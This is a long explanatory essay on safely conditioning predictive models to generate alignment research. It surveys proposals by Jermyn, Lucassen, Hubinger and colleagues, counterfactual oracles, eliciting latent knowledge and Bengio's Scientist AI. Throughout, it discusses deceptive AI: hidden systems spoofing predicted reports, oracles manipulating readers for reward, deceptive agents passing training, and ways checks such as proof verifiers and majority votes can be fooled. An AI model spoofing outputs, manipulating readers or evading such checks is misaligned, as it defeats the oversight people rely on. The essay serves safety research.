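Asking for better work usually lowers *c*. To compensate, users could raise *n*, look for a more probable condition that gets them the same work, try to reduce *s*, or limit the harm a spoofed output would do. Researchers have proposed remedies of each kind, but many of these remedies are themselves improbable conditions.

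### Predicting a world with fewer chances for a deceptive AI

Jermyn suggested asking for the contents of the Alignment Forum five years from now, with no condition on how good the research is. Nothing improbable has to happen, so the main risk is that somebody builds a deceptive AI within those five years. Users who find that too likely can ask about a nearer date. Either way, they get work the field would have done anyway, only earlier.

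Getting it earlier can be worth a lot. In an example from *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, researchers need 35 years on average to solve the alignment problem and powerful AI arrives in 25, with a standard deviation of five years for each. If the two are independent, the researchers finish first about 8% of the time. Saving them five years raises this to 24%. If a manipulated prediction means certain failure, they should still use the prediction unless its risk of manipulation is above about two thirds. (This assumes that reading five years of predicted research saves a full five years, which is generous.)

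The model also has to predict the future, not just what someone today would write under a future date. Hubinger and colleagues asked text-davinci-002 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, though it sometimes rejected an article dated 2050 and accepted the same one dated 2100. They weakly concluded that GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction. If a model places the request in the present, the condition requires five years of progress to have already happened, so *c* drops sharply. Developers could train on text in date order, or attach dates and web addresses to the training text, which would also make other conditions more credible. But training in date order mostly gives a model practice at predicting the near future.

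For longer periods, users can add an event that slows AI down. Jermyn proposed a US ban on exporting designs for machine-learning chips. American companies design most of these chips but have them made abroad, so a ban would delay the industry by a few years while it built new factories. It is also something the US government might do anyway. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a catastrophic solar flare or a collapse in AI investment, as well as the destroyed chip factories and the nuclear war described earlier.

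Adding the delaying event to the condition lowers *c* but raises *n*. Suppose users want a solution that has a 1% chance of appearing within ten years, and the model assigns a 20% probability to somebody building a deceptive AI in that time and 5% to the export ban. Assume that *s* is 1, and that the ban would prevent anyone from building such an AI but would not affect the researchers. The result then depends on the probability that a deceptive AI already exists.

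| Probability that a deceptive AI already exists | Chance of the intended world without the ban | Chance of the intended world with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 33% |
| 1% | 4% | 5% |
| 5% | 3% | 1% |

An AI that already exists could fake the ban as easily as the solution. Adding the ban therefore helps only if its probability exceeds roughly the share of AI risk from existing systems. In the middle row, that share is 1 in 21, about the same as the probability of the ban, so adding it makes little difference. In the bottom row, the share is 1 in 5, and users would do better to leave the ban out.

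Jermyn's most ambitious version uses a short delay to make a much longer one plausible. In the longer delay, a religion that finds dignity only in the fruits of human work becomes influential and turns civilisation away from AI, perhaps towards exploring space, which gives researchers thousands of years. He stressed that the short delay must come first, because otherwise a series of strange, connected changes in human values looks like the work of a hidden AI. That order helps against an AI that somebody might build later, but not against one that exists from the start. A commenter also doubted that anyone would have a model able to predict a thousand years of history before dangerous AI arrived by another route, and Jermyn was not sure either.

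Users can instead start the prediction at an earlier date, when a deceptive AI is less likely to exist already. Hubinger and colleagues consider training a model only on text from before a certain date and asking it to predict the period between that date and the present. A model whose data ended in 2015, for example, should give very little probability to a hidden superintelligence, which would put its users in the top row of the table.

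A model trained only on older text would be weaker because it has less to learn from, and Jermyn thought that text from before the internet would be far too little. The researchers it predicts would also start from an older state of the field. The model may also treat its own existence as a fact about the future and favour histories in which somebody builds it.

Lucassen points out that training on older data lets users choose conditions with hindsight. Suppose researchers spent five years on agenda A, which failed, and it is now clear that agenda B would have worked. If the original choice depended on chance events, such as who won a grant, a world where researchers chose B was never very improbable. Users can train a model on data from before the choice and condition it on researchers choosing B.

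Another option is to keep all the training data and ask about a different past, but then the model has evidence against the condition. A model trained on text up to 2022 has overwhelming evidence that there was no nuclear war in 2020. It may treat documents that report one as fiction, or as the work of an AI that has tampered with the record.

### Changing what the training data says about AI

Developers could remove all AI-written text from the training data and hope the model learns that its "camera", the procedure that collects its data, records only human writing. The model might then predict a human author even for a world full of AI systems. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that developers could control what a model learns about its camera. Any AI text left in the data would also contradict the rule "never predict an AI". Their most serious objection is that a superintelligence could direct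 what people write, and the text would still pass any test of human authorship.

Another option is to remove text from the training data that makes a deceptive AI seem likely. Lucassen expected this to make the model less capable and its predictions less useful. Hubinger and colleagues considered a broader version, in which developers remove whatever contradicts the condition they plan to impose, so that the data contains the condition. This works only if the model doesn't learn to predict the filter.

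Users could also accept that an AI may have written the text and choose a condition that makes that AI more likely to be well-behaved. For example, they could condition on all the major laboratories having adopted a particular safe method for building AI. But they would need to know of such a method first, and then they could just use it. Hubinger and colleagues see more promise in conditioning on a world with better coordination and testing than ours is likely to have, but this also lowers *c*. They think such a condition works better as a backstop in case a condition meant to exclude AI authors fails.

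In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training data can make a model predict better-behaved AI systems. They trained four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (small by current standards), on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data. They left the data unaltered for one model. For another, they removed documents that discuss AI or portray intelligent non-human characters negatively, about 9% of the web text. For the other two, they kept everything and added invented documents, about 1% of the total, including news articles, research papers and stories in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses well in the documents added for one model and badly in those added for the other.

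The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The prompt told the model that it was an AI assistant, and the researchers counted how often it picked the misaligned action. The invented documents covered scenarios like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would carry over to scenarios the documents didn't cover.

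| Training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios like those in the added documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The effect persisted after the researchers trained every model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on good examples then chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unaltered model. Developers may not need to start over, since adding the documents in a short extra stage at the end of training produced a finished model that chose badly 15% of the time, compared with 13% when the documents were used throughout training.

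Average scores on seven ability tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, which Tice and colleagues consider minor. But the model trained on the documents throughout had larger losses on some tests, falling from 85% to 74% on a set of easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on a test of physical common sense. Each model comes from a single training run, so some of this may be chance.

The added documents cut the odds of a misaligned choice by a factor of about eight, while removing discussion of AI cut them by a factor of slightly less than two. On the most generous reading, the odds of a deceptive AI in a predicted world would also fall eightfold, which would lower the floor on *c* from about 1% to about 0.12%.

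But the experiment measured how a model continues a prompt that openly names an AI assistant, not the probability it assigns to a hidden AI having written a report in a human researcher's name, and either may change without the other. The documents' effect on behaviour was also less consistent than the 9% suggests. The documents about misaligned AI made no difference in the scenarios they did not cover, and after the further training, the model trained on them made fewer misaligned choices than the unaltered one. Tice and colleagues also acknowledge that two-option questions are a simplistic test and that their models are too weak for a realistic one.

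Either change could also make the research worse. A model trained on very little text about AI has little information to use in a report about AI safety, and none of the seven ability tests would show this. A model trained on millions of invented documents about well-behaved AI might predict text by researchers who see less need for safety research.

### Choosing a more probable condition

As the exchange between Jermyn and Lucassen showed, users should impose the broadest condition that is still sufficient. *Conditioning Generative Models* gives an example of how to broaden one. Users want to find out whether a simulated researcher is really a misaligned AI, so they describe a world that offers such an AI an easy route to power. In one version, all of humanity commits to handing over its weapons and factories, which is hard to believe. In the next, the leaders of one country commit to cooperating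 with an AI if it helps destroy another country. The prompt leaves out the leaders' motive because the model will fill in the most probable one, and any motive the users invented would probably be less likely.

The same post describes in some detail a world with a machine-learning ban and two thousand years of research. Jermyn concedes that these details make the world improbable, but explains that nobody knows how to specify a *probable* world in any detail.

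A condition can also leave out anything that users don't need from the predicted world. Lucassen notes that users only need somebody in that world to write the solution down. The predicted researchers do not have to persuade a government or finish before a rival laboratory. A plan that solves the problem on paper but ruins every chance of using the solution would be terrible in reality, yet fine in a prediction. But users gain little from predicting the success of a plan whose value lies in a political victory or in training a generation of researchers, because they only receive text.

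Mild steering is another way to keep *c* high. Jermyn suggested starting from the ordinary forecast of the Alignment Forum and conditioning on researchers spending somewhat more time on the parts of the problem that users think matter most. Fields change direction fairly often, so this lowers *c* only slightly. He also suggested asking for a 2027 post by Paul Christiano titled "What I wish we had worked on 5 years ago". Researchers write posts like that even without a breakthrough, and one that describes a real mistake could save years of work on an approach that fails.

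Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking the model for research on how to condition models. They think people are more likely to make progress on that than to solve the whole alignment problem, so humans remain a more plausible source of the research. Users would still need a reason to trust the answer, and the predicted researchers might conclude that no safe method exists. In that case, a laboratory that had used its lead over its rivals to build the predictor would have wasted that lead.

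All of these conditions are probable because they describe little more than the field might well produce, so the gain from each is modest. Users have to combine many predictions to get more.

### Splitting the work into separate predictions

Suppose a solution has two parts, and that researchers have probabilities *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> of completing them. Users can condition on both parts in one prediction, or run a separate prediction for each. With *s* at 1, Lucassen gives the chance of a sound result as

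$$\text{together: } \frac{n x_1 x_2}{n x_1 x_2 + 1 - n} \qquad \text{separately: } \frac{n x_1}{n x_1 + 1 - n} \times \frac{n x_2}{n x_2 + 1 - n}$$

If *n* is 0.99 and each part has a probability of 0.01, the joint condition has a probability of 0.0001 and the prediction is sound about 1% of the time. With the parts as separate conditions, each prediction is sound about half the time, so both are sound about 25% of the time. Each separate condition is at the floor, while the joint condition is at one hundredth of the floor.

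Splitting is not always better. Comparing the two expressions shows that separate predictions win only when

$$x_1 + x_2 + \frac{1-n}{n} < 1$$

Lucassen's example has an easy part with a probability of 0.9 and a hard part with a probability of 0.1, which puts it almost exactly on the boundary between splitting the parts and combining them. At *n* = 0.99, the result is sound about 90% of the time with either approach. Two likely steps are better combined in one prediction, because a second run would add another chance of getting a deceptive AI's output while barely improving plausibility.

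The same thing limits how finely users can divide a task. The table shows the one-in-10,000 solution divided into equally difficult parts, with *n* still at 0.99.

| Separate predictions | Probability of each part | Chance that all are sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 68% |
| 8 | 0.32 | 78% |
| 16 | 0.56 | 75% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 65% |

Users might instead predict one part and do the other themselves. In the two-part example, this succeeds only 0.5% of the time, which is worse than predicting both parts at once. Lucassen showed that predicting both is always better if the parts are independent and have fixed probabilities. The same deceptive AI that spoofs one part can spoof both, so conditioning on both makes manipulation no more likely in absolute terms, while actually doing one part adds another chance of failure.

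These figures rely on two independence assumptions. One is that success at one part doesn't change the probability of success at the other. If researchers who complete the first part always complete the second, the joint condition has a probability of 0.01, and a single joint prediction is sound half the time, while two separate predictions are both sound a quarter of the time. The parts of a real research problem often share an obstacle, which favours the joint prediction.

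The other assumption is that each run draws its world independently. This is correct if the model is uncertain whether a deceptive AI exists. But the uncertainty may lie mostly with the users. Lucassen and Hubinger et al. both consider a model that is effectively certain, one way or the other, while its users can't tell which. In that case either all its runs are sound or none are, so extra runs add no risk. Lucassen warns that a deceptive AI could undermine this by keeping its traces off the internet, because the model would then stay uncertain and its runs would vary.

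Splitting the work also requires a problem that can be divided into parts. Jermyn expected parallel runs to work well if alignment consists of many subproblems that people can work on at the same time, and badly if it needs a long chain of ideas, each depending on the last.

To build a chain like that, users would want to feed one run's output into the next, but this makes the condition much less plausible. Suppose one run produces a report that researchers had a one in 100 chance of writing within a year. In the next run, users present the report as already published and ask for the second part. If researchers had a one in 10,000 chance of having written it by now, the new condition has a one in a million chance of being true, and the prediction is sound about 0.01% of the time. Asking for both parts at once would have been a hundred times safer. Jermyn wrote that research from five years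 in the future suddenly existing today "almost guarantees" that a powerful AI is involved.

According to Hubinger and colleagues, the model may eventually infer that a predictor like itself wrote the report. That inference would be correct but no safer, because the model may not expect such a predictor to be aligned. Training the model on its own outputs has a similar effect because it teaches the model that AI systems write this kind of text. Users can still use one answer to decide what to ask next, since the danger comes from telling the model that the answer is already part of its world.

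Even independent parallel runs become risky if there are enough of them. If each has a probability *p* of predicting a deceptive AI, users can expect to encounter one after about 1/*p* runs. With *p* at 1%, a hundred runs include at least one manipulated output 63% of the time. *Conditioning Generative Models* recommends sampling several versions of a textbook and checking them against each other, which is a good way to catch confused researchers, but each extra sample adds to this risk. Hubinger and colleagues mention taking a majority vote among similar runs. That helps only if a manipulated output does no damage before it is outvoted, and they note that a model might predict an AI that tries to hack the computers it runs on.

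### Letting chance decide whether anyone reads the output

A system scored on its forecasts has an incentive to make self-fulfilling ones, even if the predicted world contains no hidden AI. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a system without that incentive. They planned for the worst case, in which the system is arbitrarily intelligent, cares only about its reward, and would manipulate its readers to increase it.

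Their design is the counterfactual oracle. Before anyone sees an answer, a random draw decides whether to hide it. Usually the draw lets the answer through, and the system shuts down with no reward before people read it. Occasionally the draw hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process then waits for the real outcome and rewards the system for accuracy. Write *o* for the answer, *F* for the true value, and *I* for a variable that is 1 if the draw hides the answer and 0 otherwise. The reward could be

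$$R = -I\,(F - o)^2$$

The best answer is then the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer. Persuading a reader earns no reward, so the system has no incentive to do it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 would therefore earn 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network learned only from hidden predictions, and its error on those fell to zero. Its public predictions stayed wrong, as intended. If it had learned from public outcomes, it could have predicted 10.5 for that company and been exactly right, because publishing that prediction would have raised the profit to 10.5.

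The design suits questions that a machine can grade after the fact. The system can learn whether a medical treatment works, for example, only if somebody carries out the test when the answer is hidden. Nobody knows how to build an automatic grader for safety research. The design also requires that people not put the same question to a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first would then be predicting a world in which they read the second one's reply. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides the answer only in the planning world, the imagined setting the system uses to work out its answer.

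A pre-trained predictor has no such reward, so users would need to impose the hidden draw as a condition. Hubinger and colleagues point out that users cannot simply condition on people ignoring the predictor. People rarely ignore a powerful tool, and the best explanation for a world where they do may be that a deceptive AI has taken over. Users could instead publicly commit to obeying a random number generator, then condition on its result requiring them to discard the predictor's output. But as with other random draws, the model receives only the reported number, which an AI could have faked.

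If a deceptive AI could fake the report, the chance of discarding the output matters. With *n* at 0.99 and a one-in-1,000 chance of discarding, the condition leaves only a 9% chance of a world without a deceptive AI. A coin toss raises that to 98%, but users would have to throw away half their real outputs to make the commitment genuine. Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted hidden answers to be rare so that people could read nearly every answer, whereas users of a predictor need hidden ones to be common.

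The condition also covers only one predictor. Other AI systems in the predicted world might work out what this one would have said and act on it, which restores the influence that the draw was meant to remove. People who keep seeing convenient random numbers may also start to suspect that they are in a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that users probably need to condition on a world with no powerful AI, even friendly AI. Users would then again need conditions such as export bans and destroyed factories, which would now have to rule out friendly AI too.

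### Outputs too limited to do much harm

Users could also assume that some outputs will come from a deceptive AI and restrict what any output can do. Armstrong and O'Rourke call one such design a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a list of answers that people have already judged safe, such as "yes" and "no". To apply this to Jermyn's proposal, users could list 32 research directions they would be willing to fund and ask which one researchers will wish they had chosen. The worst a deceptive AI could do with a single answer is pick the least useful direction.

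A choice among 32 options carries five bits of information, far less than a report. Asking many such questions yields more information but weakens the protection, since answers that are harmless separately may be dangerous in combination. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want people to finish scoring each answer before they ask the next question, which could take years for research.

Machine-checkable proofs allow longer outputs. A program can verify every step of a proof, so a deceptive AI cannot pass off a false theorem unless the checker has a flaw. Hubinger and colleagues expect any checking system to have vulnerabilities, particularly if people read the output, because a valid proof can still contain text chosen to influence the reader. The program could discard the proof after checking it and report only whether it was valid. Users would then learn only one bit, but they could trust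 it no matter who wrote the proof, so they could ask for very improbable proofs.

Asking for a checkable proof works only for the few safety questions that people can state as theorems. A proof that a system is "aligned" shows only that the system meets the theorem's formal definition of the word. If the predicted text also supplies the definition, a deceptive AI could choose one that a dangerous system satisfies, and the proof would still pass the check.

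## Conditioning on facts instead of on texts

A capable enough AI can fake any observation, but conditioning on a fact excludes the worlds where that fact is false. If users condition on a text saying that people solved the alignment problem, a deceptive AI may have written it. If they condition on people having solved the problem and written the report without interference, the condition excludes, by definition, every world where an AI wrote the report.

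In Lucassen's formula, this sets the spoofing probability *s* to zero. The chance of the intended world is then 100%, no matter how small *c* becomes, so the floor disappears. Users can also rule out hoaxes, fiction and lucky experiments by conditioning on a method working instead of on a report that it worked. In Russo's terms, they would be conditioning on success itself rather than a proxy.

Access to facts would also help users who still wanted to condition on a text. They could ask the model how likely a deceptive AI is to exist, and how likely the text would be with and without one. The answers would give them *n*, *c* and *s*, so they could work out the risk before reading any of the output.

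### Why a prompt cannot state a fact

Nobody knows how to condition an ordinary language model on a fact, because the words "people solved the problem" in a prompt are only more text. In the example of the diamond in the vault, developers have scored the model only on camera images. Even so, a good predictor probably represents the theft somewhere, since the theft affects what the camera will show if somebody later removes the screen. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the problem of getting a model to report the information it has about things its users cannot see "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK).

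If we train a model by asking whether the diamond is there and rewarding correct answers, it could earn full marks in two ways. It could report whether the diamond is there, or it could predict what a person watching the video would say. These answers differ only when the video is misleading, and in those cases people cannot supply the correct answer.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their main example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Developers can check its answers about these measurements, but nobody measured sunshine, so the reward cannot depend on it directly. They prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. Such a strategy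 might still work most of the time, and the theorem does not rule out methods that inspect the model's internals.

Hubinger and colleagues planned for the case where this problem remains unsolved, asking what people could safely do with a predictor whose latent knowledge they cannot access. Bengio's group is instead trying to build a predictor that people can question about facts.

### The Scientist AI

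Yoshua Bengio and his coauthors proposed this system, the Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Bengio now leads its development at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. In *The Scientist AI* (2026), Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say the aim is to separate understanding the world from having any preference about how it unfolds. They want to make the system more intelligent while limiting its goals and its means of acting.

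*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which Bengio's team released in mid-2026, gives the most detailed account of the design. Software would first turn all the training data into two kinds of record. A factual record contains a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Almost everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a particular source made a claim at a particular time. If the Flat Earth Society writes that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards, the data record only that it wrote this.

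The predictor then has to explain why people made the claims they did. For every recorded claim, a second component, the Explainer, must include the claim's truth among the possible explanations. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 1%, and a typical source makes it 90% of the time if it is true and 10% if it is false. One source making the claim raises its probability to about 8%, two independent sources to 45%, and three to 88%. If all three copied the same press release, the probability should stay near 8%. It therefore helps the predictor to represent whether the claim is true, as well as who would repeat it.

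Users give the finished predictor a condition and a statement, and it returns the probability that the statement is true. Both can be factual claims, so users could ask how likely a certain method is to work, given that people have solved alignment. Bengio's team argues that such a predictor could also produce text, because users could ask how likely each possible next word is. In principle, users could obtain the report that researchers would write if they had really solved alignment.

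Bengio told 80,000 Hours that making an AI honest requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data. Neither change is complete. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the labelling software but gives no complete algorithm for it and reports no experiments. The design also requires developers to train the predictor from scratch rather than start from an existing language model.

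LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the paper as a formal safety case. Its main theorem concerns the risk that training accidentally produces a predictor that hides dangers from its users:

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

Suppose all the networks that training could start from are grouped by how badly they score on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Assuming that *C* is finite, the theorem follows in a few lines of algebra. The theorem is reassuring only if *R* is tiny and *C* is modest, and the paper offers informal arguments for both.

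Bengio's team argues that *R* is tiny because a major harm requires many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and the harm requires it to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make each error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is one in 10<sup>20,000</sup>. The team calls this number illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But one fault could easily cause all the errors. A predictor that had misunderstood what counts as psychological harm would make the same mistake in every conversation, and if one predictor in 100 had this fault, *R* would be at least about 1%. The team agrees that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous but expects it to be rare.

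The team also describes ELK as only partly solved, because the network could have beliefs it never expresses in words. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepts that the system may withhold knowledge but maintains that it won't lie.

### A true condition can still mislead

If the Scientist AI works as intended, a deceptive AI can no longer pass off its writing as the researchers' work. But an improbable condition still changes which world the model predicts.

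Suppose the data favour the theory that alignment is hard over the theory that it is easy by 999 to 1, and that people have a one-in-a-million chance of solving it within a year if it is hard and a one-in-100 chance if it is easy. Conditioning on a real solution within a year makes the easy theory about ten times as likely as the hard one. Users would then read about a method that works if alignment is easy. In reality alignment is probably hard, so the method would probably fail, even though nobody in the predicted world lied or made a mistake.

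The result also depends heavily on the chance of a quick solution under the easy theory. If that chance is one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the hard theory stays ten times as likely as the easy one. Nobody has observed enough comparable breakthroughs to choose between these figures, so the model has to rely on its prior. An honest model would give some weight to both and report a wide range of possible solutions, which is safer than a fake solution presented with confidence but less useful to researchers.

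Unlike users of a text predictor, users of a factual predictor can check the method by removing the condition and asking whether it would work in the real world. The model would then return to odds of 999 to 1 in favour of alignment being hard, and give a low probability of success to any method that needs it to be easy. Users could keep generating methods until one passed this test. They would be relying on the model's ability to evaluate research, so at best they would get a method whose merits the model can detect.

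Users might also try to avoid the misleading inference that alignment was easy by using an intervention. The design calls for a predictor that can treat one of its own published answers as set from outside and predict the consequences without changing its beliefs about the past. If users could set the research budget in the same way, the budget would not be evidence that alignment was easy. But the model would then predict the ordinary results of a larger budget, most of which would not be breakthroughs. Conditioning on success selects the valuable outcomes by favouring worlds where success was easier.

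The guarantees are also weakest for improbable conditions. Bengio's team proves that with enough training, and if the predictor converges as they assume, the share of queries on which it is much too confident shrinks towards zero. That share is an average over the queries people make. If the predictor is much too confident on one query in 100,000, and only one in a million is about a breakthrough, it could be much too confident on every breakthrough query without violating the guarantee.

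### A limit on harm and what it costs

Before people act on a method from such a model, they need to know how much harm it could do when the model is unsure which theory is true. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, where one of the theories is correct but it is unknown which. Averaging the theories' estimates of harm could obscure the correct estimate. Taking the highest estimate is safe, but then the least sensible theory could rule out every action. Bengio and colleagues therefore take the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible.

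They rank the theories from most to least probable given the data. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. Write *S*<sub>α</sub> for the set of plausible theories. Then

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \;\le\; \max_{i \in S_\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i)$$

holds at all times and for every action, with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability. The proof relies on the fact that evidence rarely turns strongly against the truth. The chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If it never does, the true theory always stays in the set, and the highest estimate in the set cannot be lower than the true one.

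Suppose three theories remain, with probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%. Under these theories, the chance that an action does harm is 1%, 5% and 60%, respectively. The table shows the estimate that users would act on.

| Method | Theories considered | Estimated chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Average | All three | 2.5% |
| Highest estimate, α = 0.1 | The most probable one | 1% |
| Highest estimate, α = 0.05 | The two most probable | 5% |
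| Highest estimate, α = 0.01 | All three | 60% |

If users block any action with an estimated risk above 10%, only the last method blocks this one. But a guarantee requires a much smaller α. If the true theory had a prior of one in 1,000 and users wanted 95% confidence, α would have to be below one in 20,000. An action could then be blocked because of a theory with a probability only slightly above that.

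Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated game with ten possible actions and up to 25 moves. A reward above a certain limit caused an explosion that ended the game, so the actions with the highest rewards tended to be the most dangerous. With α near 0, the rule blocked almost every action, and the player rarely died but collected little reward. The player often died when α was near 1, because the rule blocked few actions. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the theories' estimates, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. In this game, the guarantee greatly reduced the reward the player could collect.

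A cautious limit on harm is likely to reduce usefulness most for the work that users most want. Theories that make similar predictions about familiar actions may make very different ones about an unprecedented action, and a single theory that predicts serious harm is enough to block it. The pessimistic imitator of Cohen and colleagues has the same weakness, because it asks for help most often on unfamiliar tasks. Asking for more valuable work makes a factual predictor with such a limit more likely to produce nothing usable, whereas with an observation conditional it raises the risk of reading a deceptive AI's text.

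Withholding an answer is not always safe either. The Scientist AI would withhold an answer if releasing it raised the predicted odds of harm by too much compared with giving no answer. Bengio's team notes that this rule assumes withholding is the cautious choice. A laboratory could not assume this if its competitors were about to release a dangerous system.

### Errors in the facts themselves

The limit on harm assumes exact Bayesian inference, which no computer could carry out over every theory of the world. Developers would train a network to approximate it, and Bengio and colleagues list the effect of its errors as an open problem, since an AI proposing actions might learn to find the ones whose risk the network underestimates. One way to detect such errors is to check whether the model's probabilities fit together. For any statement *X* and possible explanations *z*, they should satisfy

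$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

If a model estimates that alignment has a 50% chance of being hard, and that a method has a 20% chance of working if alignment is hard and an 80% chance if it is easy, its overall estimate for the method should be 50%. If its direct estimate is 70%, its answer depends on how users break up the question, as *Latent Coherence* (2026) points out. The Scientist AI's training objective would penalise such inconsistencies, but perfectly consistent probabilities can still be wrong.

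If the software records a false claim as a communication act, the claim only shifts the odds between theories. Mislabelling the claim as a fact can do more damage, because it rules out every theory that contradicts the claim, which may include the true one. If it does, the limit on harm fails, because it requires the true theory to have a probability above zero. Measurements can be mislabelled too. Software that turned the vault's camera image into the fact "the diamond is in the vault" would have recorded a falsehood when the thief used the screen. Bengio's team expects such errors to be rare and recommends checks on data quality and more frequent refusals to answer.

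The model might also attach the wrong meaning to a statement. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when somebody records harm. While the records are accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so more data doesn't change the odds between them. If somebody tampers with the records, the data start to favour the second theory, which is wrong. They suggest keeping both theories in the plausible set and having the system avoid the first act of tampering. This works only if the correct theory counts tampering as a harm.

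*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* answers that a wrong interpretation of a statement would usually explain the data less well, because the statement has to fit many kinds of evidence at once, including paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions. This is plausible for statements about diamonds, which people have observed in many ways. It is less convincing for "no AI deceived the researchers", because every known example of deception is one that somebody discovered. The model could learn a concept that covers only discovered deception.

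Even a small doubt about a condition's meaning brings back part of the tradeoff. Suppose the model gives a 1% probability to "no deceptive AI" meaning only that nobody ever discovers one, and treats the meaning as one more uncertain fact. A deceptive AI that stays hidden would satisfy that reading, so *s* is effectively 0.01 instead of zero. With *n* at 0.99, the chance of the intended world falls to 50% when *c* is 0.0001. This floor on *c* is a hundred times lower than for an observation conditional that an AI is certain to spoof. If the model uses one fixed meaning, and its users think there is a 1% chance that it is the wrong one, the risk stays below 1% however improbable the condition is.

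## Whether a useful range exists and who disputes it

A condition is in the useful range if it is improbable enough to yield valuable work but plausible enough that a human is still the most likely author. Hubinger and colleagues think such a range exists for models that have not passed the max human level. A predictor has to go beyond its data to do useful work, but not too far. A sceptic on the Alignment Forum wrote that nobody knows how wide this range is or whether it is wide enough to be useful.

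The simplest request is for whatever researchers will have written by some later date, and it shows what a useful range could look like. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* gives an example in which powerful AI is 25 years away and researchers need 35 years. Suppose instead that AI arrives in five years on average and researchers need eight, with a standard deviation of two years for each. Without a predictor, the researchers finish before AI arrives 14% of the time. Suppose also that reading *k* years of predicted research saves *k* years, and that users lose everything if AI arrives within the predicted period.

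| Years of research predicted | Chance that no powerful AI arrives in the prediction | Chance that researchers then finish first | Chance of success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| 1 | 98% | 24% | 23% |
| 2 | 93% | 36% | 34% |
| 4 | 69% | 64% | 44% |
| 6 | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| 8 | 7% | 96% | 6% |

The range ends at about seven years, beyond which users would do better without the predictor. The best request is for about four years. With the original figures of 25 and 35 years, the best request is for about 18 years, and it raises the chance of success from 8% to 80%. If AI were only two years away, with a standard deviation of one, a useful range would still exist, but no request would raise the chance of success above about 2%.

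These figures are invented, and they assume a perfect forecaster. For real models, the case for a useful range needs five premises:

1. The model behaves as a predictor.
2. Work below the max human level could greatly reduce the danger from AI.
3. A condition that elicits such work is likelier to come from people than from a deceptive AI.
4. Developers can tell where the safe conditions end.
5. No other method delivers the same capability sooner.

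### Whether the model is a predictor

A model can predict text very well without being the kind of predictor the plan requires. Hubinger and colleagues list several alternatives that could perform as well, including an agent that pursues low error for its own sake and a deceptive agent that predicts well only to get through training. They give three reasons to think pre-training is relatively unlikely to produce the deceptive agent.

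First, prediction is a simple goal. A model that already represents the world in detail needs very little extra machinery to have next-token prediction as its goal, whereas a goal such as satisfying human preferences is complicated to specify even for a model that understands people well. Deception has an advantage when the intended goal is complicated, because a deceptive agent can have a simple goal of its own and work out during training what its developers want. Pre-training also gives a model little reason to learn about its own situation, and it never directly rewards making a worse prediction now for a later gain.

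Hubinger and colleagues see a gap in the argument from simplicity, because a predictor also has to represent its "camera", the process that collects its data, including how that process would work in circumstances absent from its training data. A deceptive agent can skip this and infer whichever version suits its purposes. In a later online discussion, a critic asked why an exact account of how developers scraped the data should be simpler than an exact account of how they rated a model's answers. The critic found the other two reasons more plausible.

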